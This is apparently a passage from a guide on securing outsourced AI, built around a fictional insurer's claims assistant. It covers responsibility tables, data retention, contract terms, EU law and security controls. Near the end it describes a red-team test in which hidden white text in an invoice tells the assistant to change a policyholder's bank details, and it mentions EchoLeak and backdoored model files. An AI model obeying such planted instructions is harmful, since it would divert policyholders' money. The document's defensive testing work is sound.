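| Check uploaded documents for signs of an attack | Application | Lead developer |
| Limit what the connector's credential can change | Application | Lead developer |
| Install new releases of the agent framework | Application | Lead developer |
| Repair flaws in the agent framework | Application | **Nobody** |
| Retest the assistant when the model changes | Application | **Nobody** |
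| Protect the insurer's account on the cloud platform | Platform | Security team |
| Secure the machines and serving software | Platform | Cloud provider |
| Make the model resist prompt injection and document its weaknesses | Model provider | The model's developer |
| Warn the insurer before the model's behaviour changes | Model provider | **Nobody** |

The head of claims makes the decisions about staff and customer data because these require knowledge of the business. The lead developer is responsible for the application, including the connector. The cloud provider and the model's developer handle the tasks that only they have the access to perform. Microsoft expects one safety system in the platform and another in the application. The table therefore lists the insurer's own check of documents for attacks separately from the platform's filter, which is in the cloud provider's row.

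The five empty rows have different causes. Nobody decided how long to keep traces because the developers bought the evaluation service to measure quality and did not think of it as a data store. CoSAI gives that decision to the customer's governance staff, so the head of claims can make it. Nobody removes credentials from traces because everyone assumed, as Cursor did, that traces contained none. The lead developer is well placed to remove them because their application produces the traces.

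The agent framework is a harder case. CoSAI expects the provider of a framework to keep it secure, but the people who write this one give their code away and have promised the insurer nothing. The insurer can't make them accountable by writing their name in a table. It can replace the row with a task it controls, which is to watch for reported flaws and then fix, isolate or remove the affected code. The lead developer can be accountable for that task.

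Retesting after a model change has no owner because the insurer did not cause the change and the supplier does not know the insurer's tests. The lead developer should also take on this task, but can retest only after hearing of a change. Chuvala writes that model behaviour can change even between minor versions, and that a customer's contract should require notice of any change that could affect its tests. The insurer rents its model through a cloud provider and has no contract with the model's developer, so only its contract with the cloud provider could require this notice. Until the cloud provider agrees to that, the security team should be accountable for following the model developer's announcements.

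If no supplier has accepted a task in writing, the insurer should therefore assume that the task is its own and make a named employee responsible for it.

### Where CoSAI departs from its own rule

CoSAI's detailed task lists mostly support the rule. Each of their 17 tasks, such as training users and securing integrations, has exactly one accountable party. *CoSAI Wizards*, an online tool based on a draft of the framework, takes its entries from these lists.

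The framework's overview table has a row for the customer and a row for the provider in every layer, across the four hosting arrangements. Of the customer's 20 entries, 11 are marked "shared". All 20 of the provider's entries are marked "provider-managed", even where the customer runs the model and the customer's entry is "customer-owned". CoSAI defines "customer-owned" as full accountability for the customer with no default controls from the provider, and "provider-managed" as owned and operated by the provider. Taken literally, the table appears to assign the same layers entirely to both sides.

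"Shared" can be read more charitably as a sign that a layer needs dividing further, because CoSAI elsewhere splits the work within each layer. For instance, when the customer runs the model, the platform layer still includes the provider's hardware, so each side owns part of the layer. Chuvala recommends this further division. If one company hosts an application and another hosts the model, "platform availability" has two owners, but "application uptime" and "model availability" have one each. This works, but the customer has to do the dividing and cannot copy its assignments from the overview table.

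Other conflicts are harder to reconcile. CoSAI grades AI agents from level 0, for agents that only provide information, to level 5, for agents that act on their own across several areas of work. At levels 4 and 5, the agent's supplier has "shared accountability with the application developer" for the agent's behaviour. Sharing accountability breaks the rule for the systems most likely to cause a dispute. The insurer's assistant is probably at level 3, where an agent acts within set limits under human supervision and the application developer is accountable for its behaviour.

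CoSAI is also inconsistent about data that employees put into outside AI services. One of its task lists makes the service provider accountable for governing such data, while its description of finished applications gives data governance to the customer. Chuvala assigns the information layer to the customer in every arrangement. That is the safer assumption for the insurer, because a chatbot company cannot know which of the insurer's documents are confidential.

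Even a perfect responsibility table binds a supplier only if the supplier agrees to it. Staff of several large suppliers, including Meta and Anthropic, helped produce the framework, but CoSAI states that the document doesn't necessarily represent the views of all its members. The framework's timetable has customers add responsibility tables to their suppliers' contracts in the first month of implementing it. A large bank might manage that, but a small firm on a cloud provider's standard terms probably has no one to negotiate with.

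CoSAI responds that its framework was never meant to set penalties. It leaves consequences, liability and compensation to regulation, contracts and company policy, and tells customers to make sure their contracts cover them. This is reasonable, since an industry group can't impose damages, but it makes the framework weakest for customers with little bargaining power, who are also least able to make up for a supplier's failures.

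### Who should carry more of the burden

There is disagreement over whether these tables assign too much responsibility to customers or too little to suppliers. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* reports that researchers at its author's company found flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months. The flaws let outsiders steal data, exploit AI-powered browsers or plant false information in a system's memory. When the researchers reported them, suppliers almost always replied that anything beyond the model, including prompt injection, was "out of scope". The article names no suppliers and gives no count, so it is hard to judge how typical the replies were. If they were typical, customers are left with flaws that they can't repair and that suppliers decline to repair.

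Wang argues that model companies should have to produce reports on how they develop and deploy their models, because customers can't govern a model without this information. The equivalent in cloud computing is a report by independent auditors on a provider's security, which the provider's customers can read. Wang still expects customers to answer for their own settings, access controls and oversight.

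Chuvala, by contrast, worked through Anthropic's products using CoSAI's layers and concluded that almost every company that builds on them "owns more than they thought". Anthropic is accountable for the model in every arrangement, but the company that builds an application is accountable for the application, its data and its use. He thinks corporate policies that make the AI provider responsible for accuracy need rewriting, because the customer accepted the risk of wrong answers and designed the application that acts on them. Chuvala sells advice on this work, so he has a reason to find plenty of it for customers to do, but his examples are convincing. For instance, companies send whole customer records to a model when a single field would be enough.

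The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had already divided 247 security objectives among five roles in the AI supply chain. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adds a role for AI agents, the "Agent Owner", who is accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. The insurer is the natural Agent Owner for the claims assistant.

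Both sides hold model companies accountable for their models and customers accountable for the data they put in. They disagree about who is accountable for harm that arises where components meet, such as when a hidden instruction passes from an invoice, through the insurer's application and the model, to the customer database. The insurer can do the most about that harm today, because it controls the connector's permissions. An agent owner who can't pass the blame on has a good reason to restrict those permissions.

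But that argument is weaker for flaws inside a supplier's product. A supplier can fix such a flaw once for every customer, including those with no security team, while customers can only work around it one by one. Holding only customers accountable would also reduce the pressure on suppliers to ship safer defaults. It is probably best to give each task to whoever can perform it, and to make suppliers disclose enough for customers to do their share. Wang's demand for proof is therefore compatible with most of what Chuvala asks of customers.

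### Accountable in the table, liable in law

The person harmed by an AI system is not a party to any of these arrangements. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned the airline's chatbot and its bereavement policy, shows why that matters. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity (CoSAI, 2026). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable.

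CoSAI attributes the case to a lack of accountability, because nobody at the airline was clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise. It gives the same explanation for a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a new Chevy Tahoe for one dollar after customers manipulated it. The explanation is plausible, and a manager with that responsibility might have compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's policy before a passenger relied on them. But having such a manager would not have changed who was liable once the passenger had the wrong answer. A table that made an outside supplier accountable for the chatbot's accuracy would not have changed this either, because the passenger had never agreed to it.

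The same would probably be true of the insurer, although one tribunal's decision about one airline does not settle the law elsewhere. If the assistant misreads a policy and a handler underpays the burst-pipe claim, the insurer can use the table to find who should correct the assistant, but not to determine who must compensate the policyholder.

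## Choosing a hosting arrangement, a supplier and contract terms

A customer has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. Afterwards it has only the rights it obtained, and it usually still has to answer to anyone its AI system harms. The choice of hosting arrangement comes first, because it determines which suppliers the customer needs and what each will hold.

### The hosting arrangements as security choices

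A customer that wants more control over an AI system has to take on more of the security work.

| Arrangement | What the customer controls | What it can see | Security work it takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application | User accounts, the data staff enter, the available settings | The activity records that the supplier offers | Reviewing the settings, training staff |
| Managed platform | The application, its instructions and connectors, and the choice of model | Every prompt, answer and tool call that passes through its application | Building safety checks, securing the application, retesting when the model changes |
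| Agent platform | Workflows, tools and approval rules, but not the engine that runs them | The steps that the platform records | Restricting each tool, tracking the credentials it stores with the supplier |
| Model run by the customer | Nearly everything above the rented hardware, including the model version | All traffic and logs, but not the training data | Patching the serving software, checking model files, running filters, monitoring at all hours |

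Extra control improves security only if the customer has the staff to use it. A small firm may be safer buying a finished application than using one that two of its developers built and never had time to test. Control matters most when the system can do damage. The customer needs to set its own limits on a tool that reads strangers' documents and changes records, but needs little control over one that polishes letters.

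An agent platform often needs the credentials for the connected tools it operates, so an intruder at the supplier could reach the customer's other systems, as happened with the keys that Fireworks held.

### When running the model oneself lowers the risk

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. A customer that runs the model itself no longer sends prompts to a model host, so thieves like those who copied traffic inside three hosting companies in 2026 would find none of its traffic there. No supplier can decide how long the prompts are stored. The model also stays the same until the customer replaces it, so a supplier's update can't make earlier test results out of date.

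A customer that hosts the model itself takes over the host's security work. An unpatched serving program or a server left open to the internet would expose the customer's prompts, and no supplier would be watching for intruders. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers hide malicious code in downloadable model files, and that a tampered model can behave normally until a secret trigger activates it. Open-weight models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, and any safety filter that the platform used to supply is gone unless the customer installs another.

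Self-hosting a model makes sense for a company that handles data too sensitive for any outside host, already has staff on call for this kind of server, and has found an open-weight model that passes its own tests. A company that would have to learn server operations on the job is more likely to increase its risk than reduce it. If it rents the machines, it still depends on a cloud provider.

### The insurer's choice

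The fictional insurer considers all four arrangements for its claims assistant. A finished application would save most of the development work, but the supplier would decide how the assistant checks invoices and might decide what the connector can change. The assistant reads text from strangers and can write to the customer database, so the insurer wants to make those decisions itself. An agent platform would probably have to hold the database credential. If the insurer ran the model itself, its data would not pass through an outside model host, but it has no team to look after the servers, and it would still send traces to the evaluation service outside the company.

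The insurer stays with the managed platform. It would reconsider if it began to process medical claims or had to hire a server team for another reason.

The organisation still has to pick a model, and on some platforms this choice determines who keeps the data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic requires prompts and answers from these models to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Claude Fable 5 accepts only one retention setting on the Bedrock platform, under which the customer shares data with the model's developer. Bedrock blocks requests from accounts with any other setting. An insurer that contracts only with the cloud provider could therefore have its claims data stored by the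 model's developer.

Reading plumbers' invoices probably doesn't require the most capable model, so the insurer prefers one without this condition. But a newer model may resist prompt injection better, so the insurer should test both with invoices that contain hidden instructions. If the older model does much worse, 30 days of storage may be the smaller risk.

### What a supplier's documents prove

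Suppliers mostly answer security questions with documents. A *SOC 2* report is an independent auditor's account of a supplier's controls. It always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. *ISO/IEC 27001* is an international standard for managing information security, and *ISO/IEC 42001* is one for managing AI. Outside bodies certify companies that meet these standards.

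Of the other documents, the *model card* is the developer's description of a model. CoSAI expects it to include the model's origins, test results, intended use and known weaknesses. A *red-team report* describes deliberate attempts to make a model or product misbehave, and a *penetration-test summary* describes attempts to break into the supplier's systems.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves out | What to ask next |
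|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | An auditor tested the listed controls over a stated period | Services outside the scope, later events, usually the model's behaviour | Does it cover the service we use? Which controls failed? |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The company manages security risks systematically within a stated scope | How well any single control works | Which controls did the company exclude, and why? |
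| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a process for managing its AI | Whether a particular model is safe or accurate | Which products does it cover? |
| Model card | What the developer has disclosed | Often any outside check, and always the model's behaviour in the customer's application | Which version? How did it resist prompt injection when it had tools? |
| Red-team report | What the testers found with the time and access they had | Attacks they didn't try, later versions | How many attempts succeeded? Did they attack the model alone or the whole product? |
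| Penetration-test summary | Somebody tried to break into the listed systems | Technical detail, other systems | Which serious findings remain open? |

Two parts of a SOC 2 report are worth reading before the auditor's overall opinion. One lists the tasks the auditor assumed customers would do, such as removing former employees' accounts. The other names the supplier's own suppliers and shows whether the auditor examined them. Many reports exclude the cloud provider, so the customer needs that provider's report too.

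All this evidence is also somewhat out of date. An audit report for a period ending in June can be accurate and still not cover a break-in in July.

Large suppliers provide a good deal of security information on request. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* provides SOC 2 Type II reports. Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the part of its standard contract that covers personal data, also requires the company to hire outside testers every year and give customers a summary of the latest test if they ask.

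A customer unsure what a good test covers can borrow from OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), which sets out the company's requirements for its suppliers. Suppliers of online services must have outsiders test the service, everything they expose to the internet and their internal corporate network. A test of only the customer-facing service could easily miss the internal credentials and development machines involved in the October break-ins at Fireworks. Suppliers must also fix critical and high-severity flaws affecting OpenAI's data within 60 days or explain what protects the data meanwhile.

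The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests asking the supplier how it makes sure that nobody has maliciously altered the model or its training data. If the supplier names a method, such as checking digital signatures, the customer can follow that up.

The insurer's cloud provider will probably have all the usual certificates, and reading them will change little. The evaluation service is a smaller company that holds traces full of policyholders' details. If it can offer only a Type I report, nobody independent has yet tested whether its controls work in practice, and the insurer should put most of its questions to this company.

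### What "zero data retention" leaves out

The promise in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) covers prompts and the model's responses. But according to OpenAI's guide to its data controls, the company may by default keep both for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and customers need its approval to be exempt.

OpenAI may still store data from customers approved for zero data retention, because the exemption does not cover features that depend on storage. These include OpenAI's hosted agents, uploaded files, searchable document stores, model training jobs and evaluation jobs. OpenAI generally keeps that content until the customer deletes it. A team could switch on zero data retention and still leave ten thousand claims in OpenAI's document store. The insurer avoids this by keeping its own document store.

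The other exceptions are narrower:

- To save computation, OpenAI may hold encrypted data derived from a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours.
- If a request runs in the background, OpenAI stores the response for about ten minutes so that the customer can collect it.
- If the model sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply.
- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews them. US law requires AI companies to report such material.
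- OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. In some of these cases its staff may read content that its software flags.

Anthropic goes further with its most capable models, arguing that it has to store requests for a period because some misuse becomes visible only across many of them. A customer with zero data retention who wants one of these models must normally turn on storage for the relevant workspace, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. Eligible companies can temporarily use the Fable models in their own internal applications without storage. Anthropic may withdraw this arrangement, which it intends as an interim step before Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers keep the monitored data in cloud storage they control.

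OpenAI's Private Safety Processing similarly uses software to scan related requests and gives OpenAI's staff only a label for the type of risk. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that "our employees can't see it" differs from "our systems can't see it", because the software has to decrypt the data to scan them. When the comparison appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

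The same article gives a good reason to want zero data retention despite its exceptions. In 2025, a court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data.

The setting covers only one flow on the insurer's data-flow diagram, the one to the model host. The evaluation service still receives a trace of the same claim, even if the model host deletes its copy.

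### A fourth party at OpenAI

OpenAI used a company called Mixpanel to analyse how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. OpenAI's customers had no contract with Mixpanel, and many had probably never heard of it.

According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it shared the affected data. OpenAI announced the incident the next day. On 19 December, OpenAI clarified that the incident had affected some ChatGPT users as well as users of its API, the interface through which other companies' programs reach its models. The affected ChatGPT users had sent requests to the help centre or logged in to the developer site.

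The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites, and user and organisation IDs. The attacker did not get prompts, answers, passwords, keys or payment details. OpenAI did not ask customers to replace their keys, but it warned them about fake messages. An email that addresses a developer by name and cites the right organisation ID looks genuine, and a developer who falls for it may hand over their password.

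OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider reviews of its suppliers. Zero data retention, a usual precaution for customers, covers prompts and answers, but Mixpanel held data about account holders. Breach clauses may not cover that data either. Anthropic's addendum, for example, requires notice of breaches affecting personal data submitted through its services, which might not include a record of which employee visited the account page. The insurer should ask for a clause that also covers its staff's account details, and require a second login factor so that a stolen password is not enough to log in.

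A contract should set a deadline for identifying the affected data as well as one for the first notice of a breach. OpenAI needed the affected dataset to work out whom to warn, but received it 16 days after the breach was discovered. OpenAI's supplier terms call for notice within 48 hours, but OpenAI hasn't said when Mixpanel first contacted it, so outsiders can't tell whether Mixpanel would have met that deadline.

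### Contract terms and what large suppliers offer

The table lists terms that would close these gaps and compares them with two large model suppliers' standard data terms, Anthropic's addendum and OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025). OpenAI's addendum took effect in January 2026. The training row also uses OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025.

| Subject | What to ask for | Anthropic | OpenAI |
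|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No use of data to improve models without written consent | Uses personal data only to provide or maintain the service, unless the law requires otherwise | No use of content to improve services unless the customer agrees |
| Incident notice | A deadline in hours that includes suspected incidents | Within 48 hours of becoming aware of a breach | "Without undue delay", with no number of hours |
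| Audit | A yearly audit, and another after an incident | Yearly at the customer's expense; sooner if there are signs of non-compliance | Yearly at the customer's expense; OpenAI may offer a summary of audit reports instead where the law allows |
| Security testing | Test results, and permission to test the customer's own part | A summary of the latest penetration test | Nothing specific |
| Model changes | Notice, with time to retest on the old version | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
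| Subcontractors | Notice, and a right to leave | 15 days to object, then talks in good faith | 30 days to object; either side may end the contract if talks fail |
| Deletion | A fixed deadline and written confirmation | Within 30 days of the contract's end, except for legal duties, disputes and combating misuse | On the customer's instruction, except for legal duties; no deadline |
| Continuity | Notice before withdrawal, and a transition period | Tests its own continuity plan yearly | Nothing specific |

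Neither supplier's addendum gives customers a veto over subcontractors or notice of changes in a model's behaviour, and both limit audits. These gaps reflect bargaining power, since OpenAI demands most of the missing terms from its own suppliers. Those suppliers must report even suspected incidents within 48 hours, hand over audit logs on request, name their critical sub-suppliers and give advance notice of any material change that could affect the security of OpenAI's data. OpenAI may inspect their records and facilities until a year after the contract ends. A customer drafting its own demands could start from OpenAI's supplier terms.

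Suppliers also leave customers with much of the liability. The services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for how it uses the output and for checking accuracy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions of the agents they direct, and OpenAI accepts no responsibility for data sent to another company's app. OpenAI offers test versions of features "as-is" and does not promise that content in them will be secure, so the insurer should keep real claims out of them.

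An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* limited each side's total liability in most cases to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Under that limit, an insurer paying 2,000 dollars a month could usually recover no more than 24,000 dollars, which might not cover the cost of writing to its policyholders after a breach. The insurer should check every contract it signs for a similar limit.

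### What a small customer can do

A small customer can rarely change these terms, but it can compare them before buying. Anthropic's standard contract already includes a 48-hour deadline, so a customer who needs a deadline can get one without negotiating.

The insurer can also make sure it uses the rights it has. OpenAI may announce a new subcontractor in a blog post, and it emails only customers who have subscribed. A customer who misses the post could easily miss the 30-day period for objecting too. Under Anthropic's terms, silence for 15 days counts as consent. The insurer should assign someone to subscribe to these notices and read them.

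If a supplier refuses a contract term, the customer can sometimes make up for it with its own work. The insurer can choose a fixed model version where the platform offers one, and repeat its tests on a schedule in case the supplier doesn't announce a change. It can delete stored files every month instead of relying on deletion when the contract ends. The customer can't replace incident notice this way, because it can't see inside the supplier's systems. Its remaining option is to send less data.

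Smaller suppliers are more likely to negotiate. The insurer may be one of the evaluation service's larger customers, and that service holds the most revealing data. The insurer can reasonably insist on notice within 24 hours, deletion of traces after 30 days and a list of subcontractors, and choose a competitor if the service refuses.

### EU law in December 2026

Some of these terms are legal requirements for customers in the EU. Suppose that the insurer operates there.

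The EU's AI Act distinguishes the *provider* of an AI system, which develops it or has it developed and puts it into use under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. A company that builds an assistant for its own staff is both. The insurer therefore can't assume that the cloud provider or the model's developer carries the provider's duties for the claims assistant. The developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Among other duties, it must tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits. The insurer should ask for this information, through the cloud provider if necessary. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from that duty unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk", which is another disadvantage of running such a model oneself.

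An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed several of the Act's deadlines. The law firm Cooley sets out the new timetable.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses; AI training for staff | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
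| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a particular level of it. Cooley's summary could give the mistaken impression that the duty has passed to governments.

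The claims assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and the assistant handles claims for burst pipes. If the insurer later adapted the assistant to price health policies, the insurer would take on a provider's duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, as well as a deployer's duties, such as human oversight and keeping logs. If the insurer let policyholders talk to the assistant directly, it would have to make sure they knew they were dealing with AI. The insurer should also check whether the marking rule covers the text the assistant drafts, now that the extra time for existing systems has run out.

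NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive that member states implement through their own laws, matters to the insurer mainly through its suppliers, because the directive does not list insurance among its sectors. It does cover energy, health and cloud computing, among others, so the cloud provider is likely to fall under it. Companies in these sectors must manage risks from their own suppliers. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours, but a report to the authorities does not replace a notice to the insurer. These details may change. In July, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a proposal to amend NIS2 and the EU's data protection law was still going through the legislative process.

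The insurer's most demanding obligations come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, most insurers and other EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. A firm that uses outside technology suppliers remains fully responsible for compliance and must keep a register of its contracts with them. Each contract must cover matters such as where the supplier processes data, how the firm recovers its data if the supplier fails, what help the supplier gives in an incident and when the firm may end the contract.

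DORA is stricter about services that support a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. Contracts for these services must also give the firm and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and provide for a transition period when the service ends. It is safer for the insurer to treat the assistant as critical from the start, because handling claims is the core of its business. The insurer could argue that handlers can assess claims without the assistant, but that argument will weaken as staff come to depend on it.

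The two model companies' standard terms allow an audit once a year at the supplier's convenience, which probably doesn't meet DORA's requirement. Large cloud providers offer additional terms for regulated financial firms, and the insurer should ask for these before it signs. The rules also allow it to pool audits with other firms that use the same supplier.

DORA also requires a financial firm to send its regulator a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Neither period starts until the insurer knows about the incident, so a supplier that takes 48 hours to give notice does not put the insurer in breach. But the delay leaves policyholders exposed for two more days, so the insurer asks the evaluation service to give notice within 24 hours. The insurer may still lawfully use the service if it refuses that deadline,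 but not if it refuses the contract terms that DORA requires, regardless of its scores.

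## Applying existing security controls to components run by others

A contract sets out what each supplier has promised the insurer, but the insurer's security team still has to protect the claims assistant every day. The team must work out which parts of its existing software controls it can still carry out, and find substitutes for the rest.

### How a control catalogue works

NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, groups its controls into twenty families, such as access control and contingency planning. Each control has a code and a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. RA-5, for example, requires an organisation to scan its systems for known flaws as often as it decides. Optional additions, called enhancements, make a control stricter.

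An organisation applies only part of the catalogue. It first judges whether a failure of the system would do low, moderate or high damage, then takes the ready-made set of controls for that level, called a *baseline*, and adjusts it to fit the system. An *overlay* is a set of adjustments already worked out for one type of technology. According to NIST, it can select controls, modify them, add guidance or fill in details that the controls leave blank.

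The catalogue allows three ways of operating a control. The insurer operates some controls itself, such as the permissions on its document store. It inherits others, such as the locks on the cloud provider's data centres. NIST calls a control *hybrid* if each side does part of the work. Logging is usually hybrid, because the provider's platform can record requests but the insurer has to switch the recording on and read the logs. If the insurer mistakes a hybrid control for an inherited one, its part of the work won't get done.

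An inherited control can fail without the customer noticing. Fireworks' customers relied on the company to protect its internal credentials and could not see that protection fail. For each inherited control, the insurer should record the supplier, the evidence that the control works, the date of that evidence and the tasks the supplier expects the insurer to do. It should also record what it would lose if the control failed, because that shows where it needs a second defence.

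SP 800-53B, NIST's companion volume on baselines, also sets conditions for compensating controls. An organisation must explain why it can't use the usual control and how the substitute gives comparable protection, then assess and accept the remaining risk. This rules out some popular substitutes, such as a clause that makes a supplier pay after a breach, because it does nothing to protect policyholders' data.

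### Change control and configuration

Change control requires someone to approve each change before it is made, but the supplier of a hosted model can change it without asking the insurer. In an annotated outline for its first AI overlay, NIST (2026) warned that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The outline concerns *predictive AI*, which estimates outcomes such as whether a machine will fail, but the warning applies at least as well to a model that writes text.

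The insurer can still control its own changes, including edits to the assistant's standing instructions, its searchable documents, its list of tools and the setting that selects the model version. Rewriting one sentence of the instructions may change the assistant's behaviour as much as a new model would, so the edit needs the same approval as a code change.

To compensate for the supplier's changes, the insurer should fix the model version, run scheduled tests, and have a switch that stops the assistant from changing records, so that staff can act on a bad test result at once. The remaining risk is an unannounced change. If the assistant handles 200 claims a day and the tests run weekly, such a change could affect 1,400 claims before a test detects it. A fixed version makes this less likely, but the supplier may still alter a safety filter or the serving software without changing the version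 label.

Configuration management requires the team to know the correct settings and be able to compare the live system with them. NIST's outline extends the list of settings to AI software, data pipelines and the model's configuration. The insurer's list includes the model version, the strength of the safety filter, the retention setting and the networks from which its platform key can be used. A script can compare the list with the live account every night and report any difference.

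The script misses any setting added after the developer wrote it, such as one for a new feature that is on by default, so someone also has to read the provider's release notes. Even then, the insurer would not learn of a mistake in the provider's hidden settings, because the script can't inspect the provider's own machines.

### Vulnerability management and penetration testing

Vulnerability management means finding known flaws and fixing them in order of seriousness. To do this, a team must be able to examine the component and install a fix. The insurer can do both for the agent framework because it has the code. It inherits the control for the serving platform from the cloud provider, which scans and patches its own machines.

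The insurer can compensate for its lack of access by subscribing to the provider's security bulletins and deciding in advance what to do if one announces a serious flaw without a fix. It might stop sending sensitive claims or switch the assistant off. The insurer is still exposed to flaws that the provider has not found or not announced. NIST's outline suggests scanning when a system goes into use, after significant changes to the model and at regular intervals, but a customer cannot scan in response to a change it does not know about.

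The insurer can't authorise a penetration test of the provider's servers, but it can have testers attack a copy of its own application filled with invented policyholder records. It should first get written approval from the cloud provider, and from the model's developer if the terms require it. A supplier's terms may forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and without approval the supplier might suspend the account during the test.

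The insurer can also run a test that assumes a supplier has already lost everything the insurer gave it. The tester receives a sample of the traces held by the evaluation service and every key the insurer has issued to a supplier, then tries to reach policyholders' records. The tester attacks only the insurer's own systems, so the supplier doesn't need to approve the test. A test like this at Cursor might have found the credentials left in its traces, but it would not have shown how likely Fireworks was to lose them.

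### Logging, backup and recovery

For a hosted model, logging partly depends on what the provider chooses to record, but all the assistant's traffic passes through the insurer's application. The application can record each prompt, answer and tool call, along with the version label and request number that the provider returns. During an investigation, the provider can use the request number to find the matching entry in its own logs. The customer database should keep a separate log of changes, which would still be accurate if someone tampered with the application.

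These records cover only the insurer's own systems, so they cannot show that an intruder is reading traces at the evaluation service. As a compensating control, the insurer could adapt Dragos's technique of planting secrets to catch prompt thieves. It could put a fake password in some of the traces, using a different one for each supplier, and raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it. But the alarm will not detect a thief who copies policyholders' addresses and ignores the password.

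Backup works only if the customer can copy a component and restore it. The insurer can copy its documents, instructions, settings and test cases, but not the hosted model. Its compensating control is to keep a second model tested and ready, and to have claims handlers who can work without either model. The second model will assess some claims differently, and handling claims by hand will be slower.

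An AI agent also makes recovery harder, whoever owns it. Suppose the assistant has been entering slightly wrong repair costs for three weeks. Last night's backup contains the same errors, and restoring a copy from a month ago would erase every correct change made since. The insurer needs to reverse the assistant's changes one at a time, which is possible only if the database log records the old value of each field and lists the assistant's changes under its own account name.

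The table shows the result for the insurer's hosted model and platform.

| Control | Who operates it | What the insurer does | Compensating control | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change control | Shared | Approves changes to instructions, tools and the version setting | Fixed version, scheduled tests, a switch that stops changes to records | Unannounced changes between tests |
| Configuration | Shared | Compares account settings with an approved list every night | A person reads the release notes | Mistakes in settings that only the provider can see |
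| Vulnerability management | Inherited for the platform | Scans its own application and agent framework | Security bulletins and a plan to pause the assistant | Flaws the provider hasn't found or announced |
| Penetration testing | Shared | Tests a copy of its application with invented data | A test that starts with everything the suppliers hold | Unknown ways into a supplier's systems |
| Logging | Shared | Records prompts, answers, tool calls and database changes | Fake passwords in traces | Thieves who read data without using the passwords |
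| Backup and recovery | Inherited for the platform; the insurer's own for its data | Copies its data and settings; logs old values | A second tested model and manual claims handling | Slower work and different answers |

The vulnerability row covers flaws in software. It does not cover the model's own behaviour, which the insurer has to handle differently.

### A weakness with no patch to install

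Suppose the lead developer tests the assistant with a made-up invoice from a plumber. The invoice includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the policyholder's bank details with the account number on the invoice. The assistant follows the instruction in 6 of 50 attempts.

A flaw in ordinary software often gets a *CVE number*, a public identifier that lets suppliers, customers and scanning programs refer to the same flaw. The record lists the affected product and versions, and often points to a fix. The assistant's weakness doesn't fit this format well because every version of the model may have it, and how often an attack succeeds depends partly on the insurer's own instructions and tools.

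Some prompt injection flaws get a CVE number when they affect a particular product. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could let a malicious email extract a company's data. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The insurer built its own application and cannot expect anyone to issue a CVE number for a flaw in it, so a scanner that looks for those numbers would report no problem with the insurer's assistant.

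The team therefore gives the weakness its own number and records it alongside its other flaws.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AI-2026-014 |
| Tested system | Model version label, standing instructions of 12 November, current list of tools |
| Trigger | Hidden text in an uploaded invoice |
| Result | Bank details changed in 6 of 50 attempts |
| Who could use it | Anyone who can get an invoice into a claim |
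| Reported to | Cloud provider and model developer, with dates and case numbers |
| Accountable party | Lead developer |
| Status | Open |
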